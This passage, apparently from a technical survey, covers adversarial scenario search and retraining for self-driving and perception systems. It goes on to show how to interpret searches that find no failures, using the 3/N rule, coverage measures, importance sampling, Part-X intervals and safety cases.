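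For numerical features, they used *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction in which the failures are most spread out. They first say that a feature with a large value in this direction hardly matters, because the detector fails whatever that feature is. Later they conclude the opposite, that the detector is sensitive to brightness, contrast and the first car's sideways position because these have large values. The first reading makes more sense when the sampling is even, because a detector that fails only in dim pictures would produce failures within a narrow range of brightness. Comparing the failure rate at different brightness levels avoids the problem.

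Dreossi and colleagues also used the table to guide the next search, restricting sampling to the car models, backgrounds and settings that stood out. This search found 329 failures in 10,000 pictures, compared with 103 for random sampling. The Halton sequence, a good general method that needs no table, found 287, so the table-guided search found only about 15% more. Training on 250 of the table-guided pictures gave 77% precision and 88% recall on the mix, the same as training on 750 failures found by random sampling.

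Finally, they repeated the whole loop with random sampling. In each round, they tried adding failures equal to 8%, 17%, 35% or 50% of the original training set and continued with the best detector. The table gives that detector's precision.

| Detector | Ordinary test pictures | Round 1 failures | Round 2 failures | Round 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 69.6% | – | – |
| After round 1 | 98.8% | 82.0% | 59.2% | – |
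| After round 2 | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
| After round 3 | 99.7% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% |

Each detector did badly on the newest failures because the search had just selected them for that detector's mistakes. The time needed to find them is better evidence of progress. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat this growing difficulty as an informal measure of confidence in the detector, but it applies only to random pictures from this one generator. The experiment also gives no rule for what share of failures to add, because the best share went from 17% to 50% and back to 17%.

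### Attacking through the renderer and the controller

The detector study picked scenes by sampling. Jain and colleagues instead used three gradient attacks. They retrained VGG-16 separately on the failures from each attack, then ran all three attacks again on each retrained network. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| Failures used in retraining | Ordinary images | New fast-gradient attack | New gradient-descent attack | New Carlini-Wagner attack |
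|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 54.7% | 68.5% | 48.3% |
| Fast gradient | 97.8% | 79.7% | 87.1% | 81.9% |
| Gradient descent | 97.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 79.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.1% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 87.9% |

The fast-gradient attack here repeats the fast gradient sign step several times. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The failures it found made the best training data, including against the other two attacks. The labels also remained accurate, since thirty people who looked at altered pictures named the object correctly 98% of the time.

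In *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, Agarwal and Chinchali (2022) attacked the whole chain from camera image to movement, so an error counted only if it affected the robot's behaviour. A neural network turns the image into *waypoints*, the positions the robot should pass through next. A model-predictive controller then computes movements that follow the waypoints and minimise a combined penalty for effort and deviation from the path.

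Every part of this chain is differentiable, including the network that generates the images from a short list of scene parameters. For each training image with scene parameters $v$, the attack looks for altered parameters $\bar v$ that minimize

$$-J(\bar v) + \kappa\,\lVert v - \bar v\rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the controller's cost. The second term keeps the new scene close to the original, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly. The attack takes a fixed number of gradient steps and keeps the scene with the highest cost.

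They tried this on three tasks: steering a simple robot around obstacles in two dimensions, picking up a ball with a robot arm without touching red boxes, and taxiing an aircraft along the centre line of a runway. The attack moved obstacles into the planned path and blurred the runway's centre line, as fog would. Moving an obstacle changes the correct waypoints, so an offline planner recomputed them for the first two tasks.

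The retrained networks were tested in conditions outside the original training data and compared with networks trained on standard augmentation, such as random blur and brightness.

| Task | New test condition | Reduction in control cost | Reduction in waypoint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar robot | Larger, more varied obstacles | 33.6% | 66.1% |
| Robot arm | Larger boxes in random places | 29.1% | 37.1% |
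| Taxiing aircraft | Night | 36.2% | 89.2% |

The aircraft result is the least convincing of the three. The image generator must have trained on night pictures to be able to draw them, so the attack could produce scenes close to the test condition, while the standard augmentation could not. Agarwal and Chinchali did include a comparison that the detector study lacks, with networks trained on additional ordinary data. Those networks did slightly better than theirs on ordinary tests, but worse and less consistently in the new conditions. They retrained only once, so the experiment does not show how the networks would fare against a second attack.

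### Recomputing the attack during training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, brought the search into the training of a driving policy. Their method takes recorded traffic scenes from Waymo's public dataset and changes the path of one other vehicle so that it is likely to collide with the car in training. A traffic model first proposes 32 paths for that vehicle, each with a probability $P_i$. The method compares each path with the car's five most recent drives through the same scene and picks the path with the highest score,

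$$P_i \sum_{j=1}^{5} Q_j\, c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0.99^{\,k} & \text{if path } i \text{ meets drive } j \text{ at time step } k \\ 0 & \text{if they never meet,} \end{cases}$$

where $Q_j$ is the probability of drive $j$ under the driving policy. Later collisions count for slightly less because the traffic model is less certain about them.

Suppose all five drives are equally likely. Path A has a probability of 0.6 and would have caused a collision at step 30 in one of the drives. Path B has a probability of 0.1 and would have caused a collision at the same step in four. With a factor of 0.74 for step 30, their scores are 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.089 and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.059, so the method picks A. Once the car has learned to yield to A, that path no longer causes collisions in its new drives, so A's score drops to zero and the method switches to B.

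Generating an attack this way takes about 3 s per scene, compared with two to three minutes for STRIVE, so Zhang and colleagues could make a new attack for every training drive. The attack is approximate because it assumes that the car will drive much as it did recently, and because the other vehicle doesn't react once the drive has begun.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others, both with the recorded traffic and with traffic that CAT had altered to attack the finished policy. They compared four kinds of training traffic. One kind contained fixed attacks, which they generated once, before training, using CAT's generator but aiming at the recorded human driver's path.

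| Training traffic | Recorded traffic: route completed | Recorded traffic: crashes | Attacked traffic: route completed | Attacked traffic: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 72.9% | 19.9% | 63.5% | 43.3% |
| Hand-written attack rules | 62.4% | 15.6% | 56.7% | 30.3% |
| Fixed attacks | 68.9% | 17.2% | 63.5% | 37.0% |
| Attacks recomputed for each drive | 72.5% | 13.4% | 67.6% | 28.2% |

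Recomputing the attacks cut the crash rate by four percentage points more than fixed attacks did in recorded traffic, and by nine more in attacked traffic. Staleness probably explains only part of this difference, because the fixed attacks also had the wrong target from the start. Zhang and colleagues report the same completion rate and spread, 63.48% ± 1.46%, for two of the policies in attacked traffic. This looks like a copying error, so the crash rates are safer to rely on.

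The attack is limited to 32 paths from a traffic model that stays the same throughout training. As the policy improves, its remaining failures occur on paths that the model hardly ever proposes. A path with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear in only about 0.3% of sets of 32 independent draws. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) therefore trains the traffic model along with the policy. At regular intervals, the method ranks the proposed paths by how badly the current policy would do against them and trains the traffic model to prefer the worse ones. The ranking uses the policy's whole reward, so the attack can also cause failures that a search for collisions alone would miss, such as forcing the car off the road or stopping it from making progress.

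*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) changes which attacks the driving policy trains on. It uses a rule-based expert to identify attacks that a driver could have survived, and trains the generator to favour them. A second network predicts, without running a simulation, how likely the current policy is to get through each scenario, and training concentrates on scenarios that match the policy's ability. The paper reports up to 40.6% fewer training steps than comparable methods, with fewer collisions and more of the route completed in both normal and adversarial traffic.

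*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares its method, SAGE, with CAT on recorded traffic. The policy trained with SAGE completed 77% of its route on average, compared with 67% for CAT, and drove 29% faster. Its collision rate was 16% and CAT's was 18%, each with a spread of 5 points, so the difference may be due to chance. CAT did better in its own paper, where its policy completed 72.5% of the route and crashed in 13.4% of drives, so part of SAGE's lead may come from the experimental set-up.

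### How retraining goes wrong

*Over-cautious driving.* A car can crash less by driving less, so a falling crash rate can hide worse driving. In the CAT comparison, training against hand-written attack rules cut the crash rate in recorded traffic from 19.9% to 15.6%, but the car also covered less of its route. Dividing the crash rate by the share of the route completed gives 0.27 crashes per full route before and 0.25 after, so most of the improvement came from driving less. Training against recomputed attacks gives 0.19. This correction is rough because a crash also cuts the route short.

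A retrained policy may become more cautious only in scenes it was not tuned on. In *Evaluation as Evolution*, a policy retrained on generated attacks accelerated harder on the tuning scenes at one attack setting. On separate test scenes, its mean acceleration fell by 98% at one setting and by 131% at another, the latter meaning that the car slowed down on average. A way to check for excess caution is to run the policy through ordinary scenes where nothing goes wrong, and to report route completion and speed next to the crash rate. In the pedestrian example, these scenes would include parked vans with nobody behind them. A single reward figure is not enough, since in *Adv-BMT* (2025) training on STRIVE's scenarios gave the highest reward of the comparison methods in collision scenes but also a higher collision rate, 0.29.

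The search selects unusual cases, so a system that trains on too many of the failures it finds gets worse at everyday ones. The losses in these studies were small. Two of Jain and colleagues' retrained networks lost about one percentage point on ordinary images, and the detector improved. However, KING's planner completed less of its route after training on failures alone than after training on failures mixed with ordinary cases. A team can catch such a loss by testing on a fixed set of ordinary cases kept out of training, and by deciding before retraining how large a drop it will accept.

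If a training drive begins when the car is already too close to the pedestrian to stop, the car hits the pedestrian whether or not it brakes. The reward is then almost the same for every action, so the policy learns nothing about how to avoid the crash. Mei and colleagues warn that such scenarios make policies overly conservative and can even cause training to collapse.

Such failures can make up most of what a search finds. Wu and colleagues counted a collision as the tested car's fault only if its front edge hit the other vehicle while it was moving faster than 0.5 m/s. When a simpler method used fixed rules to place the other vehicle close to the car, only about one collision in ten met this condition. Their own method raised this to almost one in four, so most collisions were still doubtful training material. An expert filter like KING's can remove hopeless cases. A team should also record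 the share of cases it drops, because a rising share means that the search is finding proportionally more hopeless ones.

Retraining on new failures can undo earlier fixes, even when the earlier failures stay in the training set. In the detector study, which kept them there, the best detector after round 3 did slightly worse on failures from rounds 1 and 2 than its predecessor. The other three detectors from round 3, trained with different shares of failures, had a precision of 71% to 75% on the round 1 failures, compared with 70% for the original detector, so they had lost most of the first round's gains. The ordinary test set did not reveal this, as all four scored above 98% on it. To catch forgetting, a team has to keep some of every round's failures out of training and test on all of them after each later round.

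Retraining may reduce failures only against the search used in training. *CAT* tests on adversarial traffic from the same generator that made its training attacks, so the fall in crashes from 43.3% to 28.2% could partly reflect adaptation to the kinds of attack that generator produces. The fall from 19.9% to 13.4% in recorded traffic is better evidence of a general improvement, because no attack produced those scenes. *Adv-BMT* also builds its collision tests with its own generator.

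Testing on new scenes is a weaker check than testing with a new search method, but it already shows a smaller improvement than on the tuning scenes. In *Evaluation as Evolution*, failures on the tuning scenes fell by 100% at one attack setting and 43% at the other, while failures on separate test scenes fell by 30–37.5%.

Two of the studies varied the search method. In one, training a detector on failures found by random sampling raised its precision on failures found by the cross-entropy method from 37% to 59%, and training on the cross-entropy failures raised it only slightly more, to 61%. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, training against any one of three attacks helped against the other two, but all three follow gradients through the same renderer. The comparison of retrained networks leaves out Halton sequence sampling over a wide range of rotations, which had harmed the original network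 more than any of the three attacks.

Testing with several search methods, as attackers of classifiers do, works only if the team keeps the findings of at least one method out of training. It sets that method aside at the start and runs it with the same budget before and after each round of retraining. If the team uses that method's results to choose which retrained version to keep, the method gradually becomes part of training, and the final version needs to be tested with another method that the team has not used yet.

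Uniform random sampling is a good method to reserve for testing when failures aren't too rare, because its failure rate measures the same quantity for every version of the system. In the pedestrian example with gaps from 24 to 60 m, 1,000 random runs would produce about 39 collisions before retraining. If they still produce 30 afterwards while the search used in training finds none, most of the failures remain.

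## What an empty search shows

Sometimes even the search method that a team kept out of training finds no failures. Khandait (2022) writes in *Inside the Box* that when a search of a black-box system finds no failing input, often nothing can be said about the system. That holds for most guided searches, but a tester can learn more by checking how the search went and by reserving some runs for random sampling.

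### Reasons for finding nothing

If a search finds no failures, the system may be safe at every setting in the space, though it may still fail at settings the tester left out. The search may also have missed failures inside the space because the method was too weak or the score was misleading. In the pedestrian example with gaps from 24 to 60 m, an empty search is correct if the fog range stops at 0.8, but the car is unsafe in fog above about 0.816. If the range extends to 1, an empty search may only mean that the search never left the plateau.

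Running a different kind of method can expose a weak search or a bad score. On the ARCH requirement CC2, for example, random sampling quickly found a violation and ForeSee never did. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share a limitation. Two searches that follow the same score can get stuck on the same plateau, and no method can find a failure that the choice of control points rules out.

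Testers can also plant a fault and see whether the search finds it. Suppose they slow the car's reaction from 0.5 to 0.6 s in the space with fog up to 0.8. The car then needs 25.1 m to stop, and about 1.9% of settings end in a collision. Random sampling needs 53 runs on average to find one, so a search that finds none in 1,500 runs is too weak to trust. Slowing the reaction by only 0.05 s makes about 0.06% of settings fail, and 1,500 random runs have only a 59% chance of finding one. By planting smaller and smaller faults, testers can measure how rare a failure the search can still detect, but only for the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

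The scores also help interpret an empty search. If the lowest score was still falling when the budget ran out, the search needed more simulations. If the score never changed, the search was on a plateau and had no slope to guide it. If several searches from different starting points level off at about the same positive score, the system probably has a real margin.

With the extra term for stopping short, the lowest scores in the space with fog up to 0.8 lie along two of its edges, where the gap is 24 m and where the fog is 0.8. Failures may lie just beyond these edges, so the tester should widen both ranges and search again.

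### The 3/N rule

The earlier formula for how many uniform random runs find a failure with 95% probability also works in reverse. If $N$ independent runs all pass, solving it for the failing share $p$ gives the largest share that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. After 1,500 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.2%. If the true share were larger than that, fewer than one in 20 such tests would come up empty.

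Corso and colleagues also give a looser bound, Hoeffding's inequality, under which the probability of a failing share of $p_0$ or more is at most $2e^{-2Np_0^2}$. For 1,500 runs it gives 3.5%, and a bound of 0.2% would take about 460,000 runs. It is much looser because it doesn't use the small variance of rare events. They also describe a Bayesian version, in which the tester starts with a probability distribution over $p$ and updates it after each run. If every value of $p$ is equally likely at the start, 1,500 passes again give a bound of 0.2%.

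The rule requires many runs when failures are rare. Showing that fewer than one run in a million fails takes 3 million runs, or 347 days on one machine at 10 s each. The runs also have to be new to the system, so a team that retrains on its random runs has to draw fresh ones afterwards.

The bound applies to whatever distribution the tester drew from. It limits the falsifying volume if the draws were uniform, and the probability of failure in real traffic if they came from a model of that traffic. These can differ a lot. In the pedestrian example, the falsifying volume is 3.9%, but the failure probability is about 0.02% if fog above 0.816 occurs in one encounter in a thousand and fog and gap are otherwise evenly spread. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes studies that report failure rates without evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes.

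This calculation does not work for a guided search, because the search uses earlier scores to pick each setting and its runs cluster. ForeSee's ten searches on CC2 had a total budget of 15,000 simulations. The rule would give a bound of 0.02%, but random sampling took 12 runs on average to find a failure, which implies that about 8% of inputs break CC2. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) points out that guided methods are fast because they sample selectively.

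The remedy is to reserve part of the budget for independent random draws. If 500 of 1,500 runs are random and all 500 pass, the bound is 0.6%, whatever the results of the other 1,000. Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimization begins by sampling 100 points. If those are independent and uniform and all pass, they give a bound of 3%.

### Coverage measures

Coverage measures describe how well the tested settings fill the space of possible settings, and they don't require a probability model. Dang's *Semi-formal Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* proposes using them to quantify a system's correctness when testing finds no bug.

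*Dispersion* is the radius of the largest ball in the space that contains no tested setting. Suppose the tester rescales fog and gap to run from 0 to 1 and simulates a 38 by 38 grid, 1,444 runs in all. Every setting is then within 0.019 of a tested one. With ten parameters rescaled the same way, 1,024 runs allow only two values of each, and some settings are 0.79 from the nearest test. Corso and colleagues note that dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions.

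*Star discrepancy* is the largest gap, over all boxes, between a box's share of the tested settings and its share of the parameter space's volume. In Dang's example, a box holds 2 of 7 points and a quarter of the volume, a difference of 0.036. For 100 points in two dimensions, Dang gives a star discrepancy of 0.05 for the Halton sequence and 0.1 for an ordinary random-number generator.

The usual way to compute discrepancy considers only boxes that start at the lowest corner of the space. If the discrepancy is 0.05, any such box that fills more than 5% of the space must contain a tested point, but a failing region with another shape or position could be larger and contain none. By comparison, 100 random draws without a failure support an upper bound of 3% on the size of a failing region of any shape, although only with 95% confidence.

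For long runs with a new disturbance at every step, testers can measure coverage as how much of the state space the simulation has reached. Many states may be unreachable, so coverage can stay low however many runs they do. They can instead stop testing when further runs barely raise coverage, but coverage also stops rising when a search is stuck.

None of these measures accounts for whether the difference between two settings affects how the car drives. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* gives an example in which only 4 scenarios were distinct, and another 48 differed from them only in objects irrelevant to the car's driving.

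*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) instead counts types of dangerous interaction, such as a rear-end conflict or a car turning across another's path. Its list of about 95 types comes from a large study of human drivers. People labelled a small set of recorded scenes, a vision-language model learned from those labels to label many more, and a small network learned to predict the labels from the car's own processed sensor data. Such a list shows which known dangers a test set lacks, but it can't reveal a kind of failure that human drivers never have. Yildiz and colleagues also note that errors in the vision-language model's labels carry over to the small network.

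### Estimating rare failures

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a small failure probability. The tester draws settings from a distribution $q$ in which failures are common, then weights each failure by how much more often $q$ produces that setting than real traffic $p$ does:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}.$$

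In the pedestrian example, suppose again that thick fog, above 0.816, occurs in one encounter in a thousand. The tester sets thick fog in 500 of 1,000 runs, and 106 of those 500 end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated collision rate is 106 × 0.002/1,000, or about 0.02%. With ordinary sampling, 1,000 runs would include about one in thick fog and probably no collision.

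The distribution $q$ must be able to produce every failure that $p$ can, and a poor choice of $q$ makes the estimate unstable. A single unexpected collision in thin fog would have a weight of about 2 and add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, ten times as much as the other 106 collisions combined. Corso and colleagues treat large weights as a warning sign.

The method also helps much less when nothing fails. If all 1,000 runs had passed, the 500 in thin fog would support a bound of only 0.6%, because they contain no information about the rest. Ordinary sampling would have given a bound of 0.3%.

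O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied importance sampling to complete driving systems. They simulated the vehicle under test and five others on a 2 km stretch of the I-80 highway in California. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic drove the other five, and the search could vary 404 weights of those networks as well as the starting positions, angles and speeds. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

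They used the cross-entropy method to find $q$, shifting the distribution in each round towards the most dangerous settings, for example the worst 1%. Under the learned distribution, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. The table shows the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, for a driving policy that relied on LiDAR.

| Method | Below 0.14 s | Below 0.15 s | Below 0.19 s | Below 0.20 s |
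|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1.3 million runs | 12 ± 3 | 81 ± 8 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Random, 100,000 runs | 20 ± 14 | 100 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,850 ± 136 |
| Importance sampling, 100,000 runs | 20 ± 9 | 66 ± 15 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,640 ± 140 |

Importance sampling gave smaller errors for the rarest events but no improvement for the most common ones. At 0.19 s, its estimate was about 2.5 standard errors below the one from 1.3 million random runs, which suggests it under-sampled some kinds of danger.

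The comparison also leaves out the runs used to learn $q$, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Random sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million at 0.14 s, half that of importance sampling. Importance sampling did better on a second policy, which drove by camera and whose simulations ran about 15 times slower. Learning took 20,000 runs for this policy, and importance sampling produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as random sampling. At the strictest threshold, 50,000 further runs gave an estimate of 59 ± 18 per million, compared with 113 ± 46 for random sampling.

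*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of two failure-search methods on a commercial self-driving truck: adaptive stress testing and a diffusion model trained to generate failures. Both found failures where random simulation had found none. The paper then uses principal component analysis to identify typical patterns of sensor error behind the failures and to reproduce them in other scenarios.

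*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses how far to trust the estimate. It notes that importance sampling is right on average, but that its error is hard to judge from a limited number of simulations. It derives a bound that holds for a finite number of runs and combines a margin of error with a probability that the drawn samples give an estimate within that margin.

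Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probabilities of rare events that arise from an AI agent's own random choices instead of from traffic. They alter the agent's weights until the event becomes common and use the altered model as $q$. They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of event, some with a probability of one in a billion, and compared the results with independently estimated reference values. Such checks are valuable because an importance-sampling estimate can be wrong without any visible sign.

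### Part-X and its intervals

Pedrielli and colleagues designed Part-X to estimate the falsifying volume as well as find failures. The algorithm starts with the whole space and repeats these steps:

1. Simulate some evenly spread settings in each undecided region, then choose more by Bayesian optimization.
2. Fit a separate Gaussian process to the scores in each region.
3. Use the model to estimate the lowest and highest scores that are plausible anywhere in the region.
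4. Classify the region as satisfying if even the lowest is above zero, or as violating if even the highest is below zero.
5. Cut every region that is still undecided into equal parts along a random dimension.

The algorithm runs a few more simulations in regions it has already labeled, and withdraws a label if the new scores contradict it. The falsifying volume is the share of the space in violating regions. Using a separate model for each region helps when scores change abruptly. Part-X can also divide the space using only another tool's results, which shows where that tool tested too little.

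In the 2026 ARCH competition, Part-X had 2,000 simulations per search and was the only tool that submitted probabilistic results. Khandait and colleagues list a 95% confidence interval for each falsifying volume but do not analyse the intervals in depth. The table compares some of these intervals with other evidence from the same report.

| Requirement | Instance | Part-X searches that found a violation | Part-X interval | Other evidence |
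|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.07% | No violation in 15,000 random runs |
| AT5₂ | 2 | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | Random sampling needed 74 runs on average, so about 1.4% fail |
| CC2 | 2 | 10 of 10 | 23% to 100% | Random sampling needed 12 runs on average, so about 8% fail |
| CC4 | 1 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | ForeSee succeeded in 8 searches and ATheNA in 2 |
| CCx | 2 | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | Random sampling succeeded in 6 searches, so about 0.07% fail |

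For AT1, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound of 0.02%, less than a third of Part-X's. This comparison assumes that both used the same input format, but teams could choose their own format in instance 1. In instance 2, which fixes the format, Part-X's upper bound is 0.06%, and random sampling again found no failures in 15,000 runs.

A system can have failures even when its interval is 0 to 0. CC4 has counterexamples that Part-X missed, and CCx has counterexamples that Part-X found. By Pedrielli and colleagues' definition, a region adds to the falsifying volume only if the model predicts with high confidence that the whole region fails. A region with a few counterexamples among many passing runs stays undecided and adds nothing. Khandait's thesis also reports a more cautious version that counts undecided regions. A plateau can cause a similar error, because if every score in a region is the same,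 the model's variance under Pedrielli and colleagues' formula is zero and the region looks certain to pass.

Part-X's intervals can also be far too high. Under instance 2, random sampling found a violation in all ten searches for 13 of the gearbox and car-following requirements, so the average number of runs it needed gives an estimate of the share of inputs that fail each one. That estimate is inside Part-X's interval only for AT5₄. It is above the interval for AT5₂ and below it for the other 11. Ten searches give only a rough estimate, but chance can't explain a gap like the one for AT6b, where the estimate is 0.2% and Part-X's interval starts at 3.4%.

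Part of the reason is probably that the car-following input under instance 2 has 40 parameters. Cutting each dimension once would give about a trillion regions, but Part-X runs at least 20 simulations in each undecided region, so it can examine at most about 100 regions. It also chooses many of those simulations to find low scores, which may make a region look worse than it is.

Part-X is therefore more useful for choosing where to test next than for measuring safety. Khandait suggests exhaustively searching the subregions where failure is most probable. A tester can also sample the satisfying regions at random, and 300 draws from one region without a failure bound its failing share at 1%.

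### Three kinds of claim and the decisions they support

Researchers who study adversarial robustness also have to interpret attacks that fail. *Accuracy under attack* is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. A stronger attack can only lower this share, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, for example, a grid search exposed far more errors than a gradient attack.

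A *certificate* is a proof that no change in the perturbation set makes the network misclassify a particular image. The share of images with a certificate is a lower bound on the share that are robust, because the proof method may fail on a robust image. If an attack fools 40 of 100 images and certificates cover 45, then between 45 and 60 of the images are robust.

A failure probability measures how often the system fails when situations arise by chance. Neither bound determines this probability, because a network can withstand most random alterations even when almost every image has some alteration that makes it fail, as Engstrom and colleagues found.

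A guided search that finds no failures corresponds to a model surviving an adversarial attack, and formal verification to a robustness certificate. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that certificates for small changes around one image carry over poorly to driving, where a change in the world often should change the right answer. But verifying a component still provides evidence of safety if the traffic changes, while a failure probability is only as accurate as the traffic model used to estimate it.

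| Evidence | What a team can claim | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed counterexample | The system fails at this setting | Holding back a release until someone has assessed or fixed the failure |
| Guided search that found nothing | This method found no failure within its budget | Moving on to another method or a more expensive stage of testing |
| Coverage figures or a Part-X map | Some areas have had few tests or look risky | Choosing where to test next |
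| $N$ random runs without a failure | The failing share is below about $3/N$ for this distribution | Release, if the team set an acceptable rate beforehand and the distribution matches real use |
| Importance-sampling estimate | An approximate failure rate and its error | Comparing versions, and the quantitative part of a safety case |
| Proof | No failure is possible under the proof's assumptions | The part of a safety case that concerns the verified component |

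A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It usually needs evidence from several rows of the table, and it also needs evidence that the simulator is accurate enough. O'Kelly and colleagues doubt that any single method could be sufficient for certification.

Suppose a team will release a car only if it hits a pedestrian in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters of this type. Meeting this standard takes 300,000 collision-free runs, drawn at random from a model of real encounters. At 10 s each, the runs take 35 days on one machine or less than a day on 40. A single collision raises the requirement to about 474,000 runs. If the team changes the car in response, it has to draw a new set.
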